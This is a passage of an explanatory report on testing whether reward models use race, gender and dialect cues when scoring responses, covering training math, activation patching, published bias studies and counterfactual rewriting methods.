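# Testing whether reward models use protected attributes internally when they score responses

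## Reward models, protected attributes and the causal terms needed

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. A higher score means that people would probably judge the response more helpful, safer or better written. Developers use reward models late in chatbot training, to teach a language model that already writes fluent text which of its possible answers people prefer. The usual name for this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

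Since the score shapes what the language model learns, researchers have asked whether it depends on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, gender, religion or disability for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The simplest test is to change a name or a dialect in the text and compare the scores. Several teams have found gaps this way, but one cannot tell from a gap which computation inside the network produced it. Investigating that requires an understanding of how the score is computed and a few terms from the study of cause and effect.

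### How a reward model learns

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses, and a label marking which response a person (or sometimes another language model) preferred. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it sets the probability of the preference at

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

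where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the preferred response scores 4.0 and the rejected one 2.8, the formula gives a probability of 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes the model harder to change.

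The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss. *OR Else* (2026) notes that training therefore does not fix the zero of the scale. Because both responses in a pair share a prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 4 under one prompt and 3 under another therefore need not mean that the model rates the first response higher in any useful sense.

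The loss also does not depend on why annotators preferred a response, so training moves the model toward whatever quality led them to choose it, whether that was accuracy or a familiar dialect. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) observes that neither the preference data nor the Bradley-Terry model explicitly accounts for fairness between groups.

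*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ways developers use a trained reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. The outcome of best-of-n sampling depends only on how the responses rank. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap between scores matters too, because the objective trades score against the penalty, and a large gap can justify more drift than a small one. Elle's (2025) argument in *Reward Model Perspectives* that only the ranking affects the outcome is therefore right for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning.

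Reward models of this kind are now used alongside other sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes automatic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics with separate criteria that a language model grades. *RubricBench* (2026) traces a move away from single opaque scores toward judges that write out their reasoning. A single score is still more practical for studying a model's internals, because there is only one output number to explain.

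### From text to score

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers typically build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the component that predicts the next word with a linear map from the final internal state to one number.

The language model is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers known as the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Within a layer, attention carries information between positions, and the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation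 Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) explains that this property lets an investigator replace the vector at one layer without modifying the rest of the network. The numbers that any part of the network produces for a given input are its activation.

In the standard recipe only the last token counts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that training and use both discard the outputs at every other position. By that point attention has had the chance to gather information from the whole prompt and response into the final vector, h, and the score is

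r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights called the reward direction, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two models with 32 layers each, one of which uses a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. An invented model with two layers and three numbers per position is enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1, 0) and b = 0.5.

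| Part | What it adds to the residual stream | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0.5, 1.0, 0) | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (1.0, 0, 3.0) | 2.0 |
| Layer 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Constant b | – | 0.5 |
| Total | h = (2.0, 0.5, 3.0) | 4.0 |

The third number in h has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the final sum. Suppose it tracks the gender of a name in the text, at +3 for a woman's name and −3 for a man's. If layer 2 doesn't use it, the score is 4.0 for both names. But suppose layer 2 adds to the first number 0.2 plus one tenth of the third. It then adds 0.5 for a woman's name, as in the table, and −0.1 for a man's, which lowers the score to 2.8. The third number's own contribution is zero in either case, yet changing it from +3 to −3 after layer 1 lowers the score by 1.2. Nadaf stresses the same distinction for real reward models, between what a part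 contributes to the final sum and what happens when one alters that part.

Not every reward model fits the formula exactly. Most transformers rescale the vector just before the readout. Some reward models also have no single fixed reward direction. *OR Else* trained a small two-layer network as the head instead of a linear map, and ArmoRM, which Nadaf tested, combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt.

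### The attribute and its cue

A reward model receives only text, so an experiment can change the cues to a person's race or gender but not the attribute itself. A cue is the words or style that signal the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun, a self-description or a dialect. Researchers usually build a counterfactual pair, two texts meant to differ only in the cue, and many of the difficulties in this field arise because the texts may also differ in other ways.

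Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, show that language models can respond differently to different cues for the same attribute. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three language models (not reward models), signalling the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. They then measured how each cue shifted the answers from request to request. The choice of cue affected these shifts more than the choice of group. Shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66.

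A cue to a protected attribute also conveys other information. A first name suggests social class as well as race. Dialect changes grammar and vocabulary, and not everyone who speaks African American English is Black, nor do all Black Americans speak it. Any of these features can act as a proxy, meaning that it correlates with the attribute and lets a model treat groups differently without representing the attribute itself. Proxies matter more because users rarely state their group when they write a prompt, as Song and colleagues note.

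A cue can appear in three places, and a score difference means something else in each.

- **The user's description in the prompt.** Elle placed sentences such as "I was born as a female" before a survey question and scored the possible answers. Tonneau and colleagues used a line of stored memory that gave the user's name.
- **A person under discussion.** One of Elle's test items describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The candidate responses name one man or the other, or state that the answer is unknown. The user's own identity plays no part.
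- **The style or self-description in the response.** Kumar and colleagues put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical responses. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared scores for responses in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, and in other experiments they translated the prompts as well.

Where a cue appears matters because the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. When the cue is in the prompt and the response is held fixed, changing the cue may only shift the score by a constant for that prompt. Training doesn't determine this constant, and it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A prompt cue's effect is therefore better measured by whether it widens, narrows or reverses the gap between responses. When the cue is in the response, the two versions are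 compared under one prompt, and the language model learns to write whichever one scores higher.

### Treatment, mediator, outcome and identification

The treatment is what an investigator deliberately changes, here the cue. The outcome is the quantity that might change as a result, here the score or the gap between two scores. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. In the invented model above, the third number after layer 1 is a mediator when layer 2 uses it, and the total effect of swapping the name is 1.2. Causal mediation analysis splits the total effect into an indirect effect through the mediator and a direct effect that doesn't involve it.

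Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. In the invented model, a researcher would run the text with the woman's name, overwrite the third number after layer 1 with −3, and let layer 2 proceed. The score drops to 2.8, just as it does when the name changes. Anderson and colleagues describe patching as an intervention on the network's own computation and contrast it with probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict an attribute from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the attribute, but not whether anything later in the network depends on them.

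A quantity is identified if the available data or experiments, under stated assumptions, fix its value. Preference data, for example, cannot identify the zero of the reward scale, however much of it there is. With an open reward model, many causal quantities are easy to identify, because one can score both texts and subtract. It is much harder to find out what a particular woman would have written, and what her record would look like, had she been a man, because nobody observes either. Anderson and colleagues note that the usual approach needs an explicit causal model of how a person's characteristics depend on one another, and that even with one, hidden common causes in the real world often leave the effects unidentifiable. Full access to the network does not help, because the missing information is about people.

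### Encoded, used, unfair

It is easy to confuse whether a reward model encodes an attribute, uses it, or uses it unfairly. The model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be recovered from its activations. It uses the attribute if changing that encoding changes the score. The use is unfair if the score should not depend on the attribute in that setting, which is a moral or legal judgement that measuring activations cannot settle.

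A model can encode an attribute but hardly use it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied Mistral-7B, which is a language model and not a reward model, with identities such as "Asian and Hindu" or "aged 18–29 and Democrat". It compared the distances between groups inside the network with the distances between those groups' answers in Pew Research Center surveys. At certain attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63, although the match was weak for combinations of race and religion. Swapping the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Patching did find one statistically clear causal pathway, but in a type of identity whose internal arrangement matched the surveys poorly.

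A reward model can also use a protected attribute without being unfair. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) list age as a characteristic that society protects, but they treat age, unlike gender, as a legitimate consideration for an educational chatbot. A reward model that prefers a simpler explanation of fractions when the user is ten years old is using age, and few people would object. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that a model's sensitivity to a phrase such as "I am a woman" is not inherently a problem.

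The three claims may not build on one another, because a model could be unfair without encoding the protected attribute. OLMo-2, one of three language models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, is a possible example. When asked to infer the user's race, it never answered "Black" for prompts in African American English. Yet its answers to questions chosen so that race should make no difference varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Dialect may be acting as a proxy without any internal representation of race. The evidence doesn't prove this, because a model's stated guess is a poor guide to what its activations encode, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge. But speakers of the dialect would get different advice whether or not a probe could find race inside the network.

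## What demographic tests of reward scores show, and what they cannot

Researchers have tested reward models with dialects, survey questions, stereotypes, images and statements of identity. Almost every study found that scores differ between groups, but which group scores higher depends on the model, the training data and the wording of the test.

### Changing the cue in what the model scores

Kumar and colleagues found the largest gaps. They trained reward models on public preference data, then put short identity statements in front of responses. They used two measures. For the winrate deviation, they attached different statements to two copies of the same response and subtracted 0.5 from the share of comparisons in which the model chose the first copy. Zero means no overall preference, and 0.5 means the model always chose the first copy. For the accuracy deviation, they attached statements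 to two different responses, one of which people had preferred, and measured how much the model's rate of choosing the preferred response changed.

One of the reward models, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on upvotes from a Reddit forum for legal advice. It scored responses with "I am a woman." above those with no statement in 98.8% of cases, and above those with "I am a man." in about 90%. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." in about 79%. Without any statements, the model scored the preferred response higher 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." before only the worse response lowered that accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15. For a model trained on a human resources forum, identifying the writer of the better response as a man and the writer of the worse one as a woman lowered accuracy to 47%, below chance.

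These models favoured women and Black people, but the pattern changed with the training data. Models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which language models wrote the responses, tended to choose no gender statement over either one, and "I am white." over "I am black." The underlying language models' preferences differed before reward training and were similar after training on the Reddit data, so Kumar and colleagues trace most of the bias to the preference data.

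People rarely open an answer with "I am a woman," and any self-description makes a response look more like a personal comment on Reddit. That may be why even "I am a man" beat no statement 93% of the time. Comparing the two gender statements with each other avoids this problem. Another limitation is that these reward models read both responses in one text, so they could compare the statements directly, which a model that scores each response alone cannot do.

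Dialect is a more natural cue. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and used rule-based software to translate them into African American Language. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points across 17 reward models, and significantly in 12 of them. All 17 gave higher scores to the White Mainstream English versions, with moderate to large effect sizes (Cohen's d from 0.44 to 1.03). They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language. One model ranked a refusal first when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but ranked a response containing a PIN first when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

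The result was less consistent on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Nine models scored the African American Language version significantly higher, six scored the White Mainstream English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The translation software may partly explain the discrepancy, since speakers of the dialect rated the output of one of the two tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models are not trained to score. The evidence for a penalty is therefore much stronger for machine-translated dialect than for the dialect as people write it.

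Reward models for image generators score a picture, usually against a text description. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with pictures of people of various races and descriptions that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score. With the reward model HPS, 89% of the pictures first classified as non-White ended up classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Pictures first classified as White overwhelmingly stayed that way. With PickScore, the share of pictures with sexual content rose by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

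When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures directly, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, differences between men's and women's scores followed the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. The matched pictures also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. The race classifier relied on CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so some of the apparent shift could come from features the classifier and HPS share.

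### Agreement with groups, and stereotypes

Some studies compare a reward model's scores with the judgements of different groups, without changing any cue. Elle had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The level of agreement depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt had very little effect.

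In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited nine reward models using ratings that more than 1,500 people around the world had given to chatbot responses. They compared groups by nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. For each pair of responses, they checked whether the model and the person ranked them the same way. They then calculated the largest difference in agreement between any two groups for each attribute. Depending on the model, this difference ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and from 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. The larger differences for religion may be partly statistical, because the largest gap among ten religious groups, some of them small, tends to exceed the largest gap among three genders. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions was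 not statistically significant.

In a second test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would, and had a reward model score the answers. Answers written as non-binary people averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for women and −5.57 for men. The lower average could reflect how the language models imitate non-binary people as much as how the reward model treats their views.

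Unequal agreement can be unfair, but it is not evidence that a model internally represents a rater's group. The text that the model scores may contain no cue to the rater's religion or region. A model's scores can match Southerners' preferences because its training data favoured answers that Southerners also favour.

Li and colleagues also proposed a repair called FaRM, which fine-tunes the reward model to reduce the squared difference between its scores for paired responses that represent different groups. It penalizes moving the model's weights far from their original values. Without that penalty, a model that gave every response the same score would be a perfect solution. In a model built on Llama 3.2, FaRM reduced the average agreement gap from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9% to 73.9%. Choi and colleagues instead build fairness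 constraints into the original training, for example by requiring equal rates of correct ranking across groups.

Stereotype tests have produced the least consistent results. StereoSet offers stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and irrelevant ways to continue a sentence. Elle found that two of the seven models favoured stereotypes while others had little preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that some apparently neutral results are averages of opposite biases. They used the logarithm of the ratio of anti-stereotypical to stereotypical choices, so zero means an even split and a negative number means the model chose stereotypes more often. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored −0.04 overall, which combined −0.56 for gender and −0.32 for professions with +0.29 for race and +0.42 for religion.

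Tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM had almost no preference between male and female versions on WinoGender, which changes only the gendered words in sentences about occupations, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The instructions also affect the results. In the same study, adding an explicit request to complete the sentence reduced the Skywork model's preference for male versions on WinoGender by more than half.

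### Identical responses under swapped prompts

The tests so far change the response or compare it with people's opinions. A stricter design keeps the response the same and changes only the prompt, so any difference in the score must come from the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male, and kept the pairs where they judged that the answer should not change. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Demir and colleagues kept only the responses that had no race or gender words to swap, and scored each one under both prompts.

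| | Race (white minus black prompt) | Gender (male minus female prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score difference | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Mean size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Share of comparisons with a higher score under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean difference for responses to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Mean difference for responses to the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

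The same response scored higher, on average, when the prompt described a white person or a man. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the language model originally wrote the response for. Changing the person described from black to white raised the score by 0.331 for responses written for the white prompt, but by only 0.153 for those written for the black prompt.

Demir and colleagues split these figures into two parts. The average of 0.331 and 0.153 is 0.242, a constant preference for the white prompt whichever prompt the response was written for. Half the difference between them is 0.089, a bonus that a response receives under its own prompt. The bonus adds to the constant preference when the response was written for the white prompt (0.242 + 0.089 = 0.331) and subtracts from it when the response was written for the black prompt (0.242 − 0.089 = 0.153). For gender, the constant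 preference is about 0.23 and the bonus about 0.15.

The constant preference looks like the more serious finding because it is larger, but it is one of the prompt-specific constants that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. Writing c(x) for the constant under prompt x, the loss depends only on

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

A white prompt and a black prompt can each have their own c(x), so a reward model with a constant preference of 0.24 would fit the preference data as well as one with no preference. The 0.24 is a real property of this network, but fitting the annotators' choices did not require it.

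The bonus does not cancel in this way. An average response to the white prompt and an average response to the black prompt can both be scored under each prompt. Changing the prompt from black to white shifts the gap between their scores by 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 in favour of the first response. The corresponding shift for gender is 0.291. These numbers compare responses under the same prompt, and the loss does constrain such comparisons.

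### What reinforcement learning does with the bonus

Whether either part affects a chatbot depends on how training uses the scores. Demir and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, here 16, and the reward model scores them all. GRPO then converts each score rᵢ into a relative one:

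zᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + 0.0001)

Training makes responses with a positive z more likely and those with a negative z less likely. If every score in the group rises by 0.24, the mean rises by 0.24 and the standard deviation does not change, so every z stays the same. The constant preference therefore has no effect on GRPO training. It would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only conversations that score above a fixed threshold.

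The bonus is different because it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a prompt mentions a woman, and the language model writes a general answer and one subtly tailored to a woman. Without the bonus, the general answer scores 4.10 and the tailored one 4.00. A bonus of 0.15 raises the tailored answer to 4.15, so it now scores higher, and GRPO makes answers like it more likely. Lowering both scores by 0.24 would not change their order. Under the corresponding prompt about a man, the tailored answer gets no bonus and scores below the general one. Over many steps, the language model learns to answer the two prompts differently.

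If all 16 responses were equally tailored, the bonus would cancel too. It has an effect because responses to the same prompt vary in how tailored they are. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.15 can have a large effect when the scores are otherwise close together.

Demir and colleagues then trained a language model in this way and tracked how it treated different groups. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts, in conversations that didn't mention people. It treated groups alike but was not very helpful. A thousand steps of ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but also widened the differences in how it treated groups. The gap grew in yes-or-no decisions about people who differed only in race or gender, and the model got worse at questions for which equal treatment is the right answer. Other language models judged its open-ended answers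 more likely than before to change in substance or tone with the person's identity, or to comment on that identity unprompted.

BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of stereotypes, did not detect the problem. The trained model scored as less biased on it than the starting model.

The best evidence that the reward model contributed comes from comparing scores under the same prompt. Demir and colleagues used the prompt for one group to score both the responses written for that group and those written for the other group, after swapping any demographic words. The two sets of scores were nearly the same before GRPO. Afterwards the gap had widened, with higher scores for the responses written for the group in the prompt. The experiment did not include a reward model without the bonus, so it does not show how much of the widening the bonus caused. It also used only one reward model and one small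 language model.

The researchers tried four changes to training that penalise or offset differences between the paired prompts. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, one of the corrected models generated a statement that race has no bearing on the matter for a white user and a referral to programmes run by Black-led institutions and churches for a Black user.

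### Why scores do not reveal the mechanism

These studies all measure either a total effect or a difference in agreement. When the response is identical and only the prompt changes, a gap in scores proves that information about the demographic cue reached the final score, because the score depends only on the text. It does not prove that the model internally represented the person's race while computing the score.

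1. A behavioural test records texts and scores, but nothing that happens between them.
2. In any given set of test texts, some features change together. For example, a first name that suggests a person's race often suggests their social class too.
3. Reward models that rely on different features can therefore give the same score to every text in the set.
4. Some of those models use a representation of race and others do not.

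We therefore cannot tell from the scores on those texts whether the model uses a representation of race. The second premise describes how people build tests, and a better test can weaken it. Four invented reward models are enough to demonstrate the third and fourth premises. Each scores pairs of responses that differ only in a first name.

| Invented model | Score with a name common among white people | Score with a name common among Black people | Effect on the first score of overwriting one race activation |
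|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Class model | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Cancelling model | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.3 or +0.3 |
| Blind model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The race model adds 0.5 when an internal feature indicates that the person is white, and the class model adds 0.5 when a different internal feature indicates that the person is middle class. Both give 4.5 and 4.0 on every test pair, because every name in the test that suggests a white person also suggests a middle-class one. The class model may also encode race without using it to compute the score.

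People with the second set of names lose 0.5 in both models, but the two models need different fixes. Removing the race feature would fix the race model and leave the class model unchanged. The models may also score responses differently outside the test. A response that makes clear that its author is a Black surgeon would still lose 0.5 in the race model but might lose nothing in the class model.

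A reward model can use race even when a demographic test finds no gap in its scores. The cancelling model, for example, encodes race in two activations. For a name common among white people, the path through one activation raises the score by 0.3 and the path through the other lowers it by 0.3. The net effect is zero, as it is for the blind model, which ignores the name. But the cancelling model does use race, since overwriting either activation alone would change the score. Later fine-tuning that weakened one path would leave a gap of up to 0.3.

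In the cancelling model, every pair has a gap of zero, so no way of sorting the results would reveal the cancellation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a different kind of cancellation in the Skywork model, where opposite biases on different test items averaged out. Sorting the items by category revealed those biases.

Some repairs could produce exact cancellation, although none of these studies demonstrates it in a real reward model. FaRM penalises the difference between two scores, and a network can shrink that difference either by removing the path that produces it or by adding an opposing one. Kumar and colleagues instead retrained a model on data with randomly assigned identity statements. Its preferences between groups nearly disappeared, but we cannot determine from the scores whether the model stopped using the statements or learned to offset them.

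### Would more varied tests be enough?

One objection is that these examples only show the weakness of a narrow test, and that a broader test could separate the race model from the class model without looking inside the network. The test could state the person's occupation and income in the text and vary them independently of the name. If the gap remained at 0.5 when class was fixed, the class model would be wrong, and if the gap disappeared, the race model would be wrong.

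Researchers have used controlled comparisons to rule out rival explanations for differences in reward scores. In StereoSet, the irrelevant sentences are shorter on average than the stereotypical ones, so a model that appears to favour relevant sentences might only be favouring longer ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated the comparison with irrelevant sentences of matching length, and the preference remained. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that gender had a weaker effect on occupation scores in pictures that included uniforms and workplaces than in pictures of faces alone. This is consistent with the reward models using gender partly as a substitute for missing information about the job.

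A behavioural test can rule out any explanation that predicts a different score for some text, but only if someone tests that text, and nobody can test every text. A cancelling model might balance its two paths in short responses but not in long ones, or under one set of instructions but not another. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to StereoSet, InternLM2-7B went from favouring anti-stereotypes (+0.37) to favouring stereotypes (−0.22). More testing makes such surprises less likely but cannot eliminate them.

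If the cancelling model's paths always balance exactly, it will give every possible text the same score as the blind model, and no amount of testing of scores could tell the two apart. The difference seems to have no practical importance for someone who uses the model as it stands. But it matters to a developer who plans to fine-tune the model, since the two networks may respond differently, and to an auditor who has to say whether the model uses race at all.

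Some explanations are also hard to separate because the cue always appears with other features that could explain the score. A reward model might give low scores to African American Language because it infers that the writer is Black, or because the grammar is rare in its training data, and one cannot write in the dialect without using its grammar. Adding "I am black." to a text in White Mainstream English would separate race from grammar, but it would test a different cue, and Tonneau and colleagues found that language models can respond quite differently to different cues for the same group. Another test would compare the dialect with other non-standard varieties of English. A similar penalty for all of them would be evidence that grammar lowers the scores. But those varieties also suggest the writer's region, class and ethnicity, so the comparison would narrow the possibilities without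 isolating race.

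## Changing only the demographic attribute in a text

To find out how much a cue changes a reward model's score, a researcher needs counterfactual pairs that really do differ in nothing but the cue. The total effect of the cue is the average difference in score within those pairs:

total effect = average of [ r(x, y with the cue) − r(x, y without the cue) ]

This formula applies when the cue is in the response. If the cue is in the prompt, the outcome to compare is the difference between the scores of two fixed responses.

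A raw difference is easier to calculate. It is the average score of texts that happen to contain the cue, minus the average score of texts that don't. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, such as topic or length, so the raw difference mixes the effect of the cue with the effects of those other differences.

The two approaches can give opposite results about the direction of a bias. Mire and colleagues compared human-written pairs in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and one reward model built on Mistral 7B gave slightly higher scores to the dialect versions (an effect size of 0.11). Across all the human-written texts, however, the same model tended to give lower scores to texts more typical of the dialect (a correlation of −0.17). The correlation alone would suggest that the model penalises the dialect, but it may instead reflect differences in subject or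 length between the texts most typical of the dialect and the others.

### Rewriting a text twice

Pairs of texts that differ in only one attribute rarely occur naturally, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite a text with that attribute changed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) showed in *RATE* that this can introduce a large error. They told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a response, but it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore also measures the effect of those changes.

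Their solution is to rewrite the text twice and ignore the original's score:

1. Rewrite the response so that the attribute switches, for example from a positive review to a negative one.
2. Rewrite the result so that the attribute switches back.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.

Write y′ for the first rewrite and y″ for the second. The difference for each response is

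δ = r(x, y″) − r(x, y′) if the original had the attribute

δ = r(x, y′) − r(x, y″) if it did not

and the average of δ over all responses is the estimate of the total effect. Averaging only over the responses that originally had the attribute gives the effect for texts of that kind, which can differ from the effect for the rest. Removing dialect features from texts by people who speak the dialect may not change scores by the same amount as adding those features to other people's texts.

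To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute that should have no effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. These are the scores for two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos added | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos added | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

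The raw difference between the originals is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, so an initial vowel appears to lower the score a lot. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. This average is still wrong, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos when it removed the vowel. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Both rewrites of the first review are free of typos, so the typo correction doesn't affect the difference between them.

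The same happened across the full set of reviews. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the raw difference and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

### Two assumptions

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The second is that the score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and features the rewriter never alters, and one that depends on features it may alter by accident.

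Let a₁ and a₀ be the first part with and without the attribute, and let e′ and e″ be the second part after the first and second rewrites. For a response that originally had the attribute,

δ = (a₁ + e″) − (a₀ + e′) = (a₁ − a₀) + (e″ − e′)

Under the first assumption, e″ and e′ have the same average, so the last term averages to zero, leaving only the total effect. Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is then correct on average and converges to the true value as the number of responses grows. They present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, and do not claim that real rewrites always meet them.

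A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which length should hardly affect, and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The raw difference rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed flat. With real reward models, the raw differences for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. Some of the reported bias towards long answers in reward models may therefore be an artefact of comparing different texts.

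These experiments dealt with attributes such as sentiment and length. Race and gender raise a further difficulty because many texts contain no sign of either. When Reber and colleagues asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter added phrases such as "frustratingly square". A rewriter told to make an ordinary recipe sound as if a Black person wrote it would also have to invent something, and might well rely on a stereotype.

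### Into and out of a dialect

The first assumption is least likely to hold for dialect. Language models are trained on far more mainstream English than African American Language, so their writing may be clumsier in the dialect.

Suppose the dialect itself lowers a score by 0.3. Rewriting into the dialect adds awkward phrases that lower the score by another 0.4, and rewriting into mainstream English adds polish that raises it by 0.2. The double-rewrite estimate is then −0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.9, three times the true effect, and using more texts would not reduce the error.

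A single rewrite would do better in this case. If the originals are neither awkward nor polished, it gives −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 for texts originally in mainstream English and −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 for texts originally in the dialect. With equal numbers of each, the average is −0.6. The second rewrite makes the estimate worse because it replaces an original that had no errors.

Mire and colleagues did not use this method, but their two sets of pairs were made by translating in opposite directions. In the first set, software translated the RewardBench texts into the dialect, so any awkwardness from translation was in the dialect texts, and every model preferred mainstream English. In the second, people translated human-written dialect texts into mainstream English, so any awkwardness was in the mainstream English texts, and the results were mixed.

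A general penalty for translated text would produce a pattern like this, although the lack of prompts in the second set may also have contributed. Speakers of the dialect judged each of the software's ten grammar rules correct at least 91.4% of the time, but this does not rule out a translation penalty, because a text can follow every rule and still not sound like something a speaker would write.

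A better experiment would start with comparable texts in both dialects and translate each text into the other dialect. Suppose translation lowers scores by the same amount, c, in both directions, and using the second dialect instead of the first changes a score by t. Subtracting the first-dialect score from the second-dialect score then gives t − c for texts translated into the second dialect and t + c for texts translated into the first. The average of these two results is t, and the difference between them is 2c.

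The second assumption may fail too. A reward model might penalise a typo more heavily in African American Language than in mainstream English. The double-rewrite method would then measure the effect of dialect in the rewriter's tidy prose and miss the larger effect in real messages that contain typos.

### Swapping words by a fixed rule

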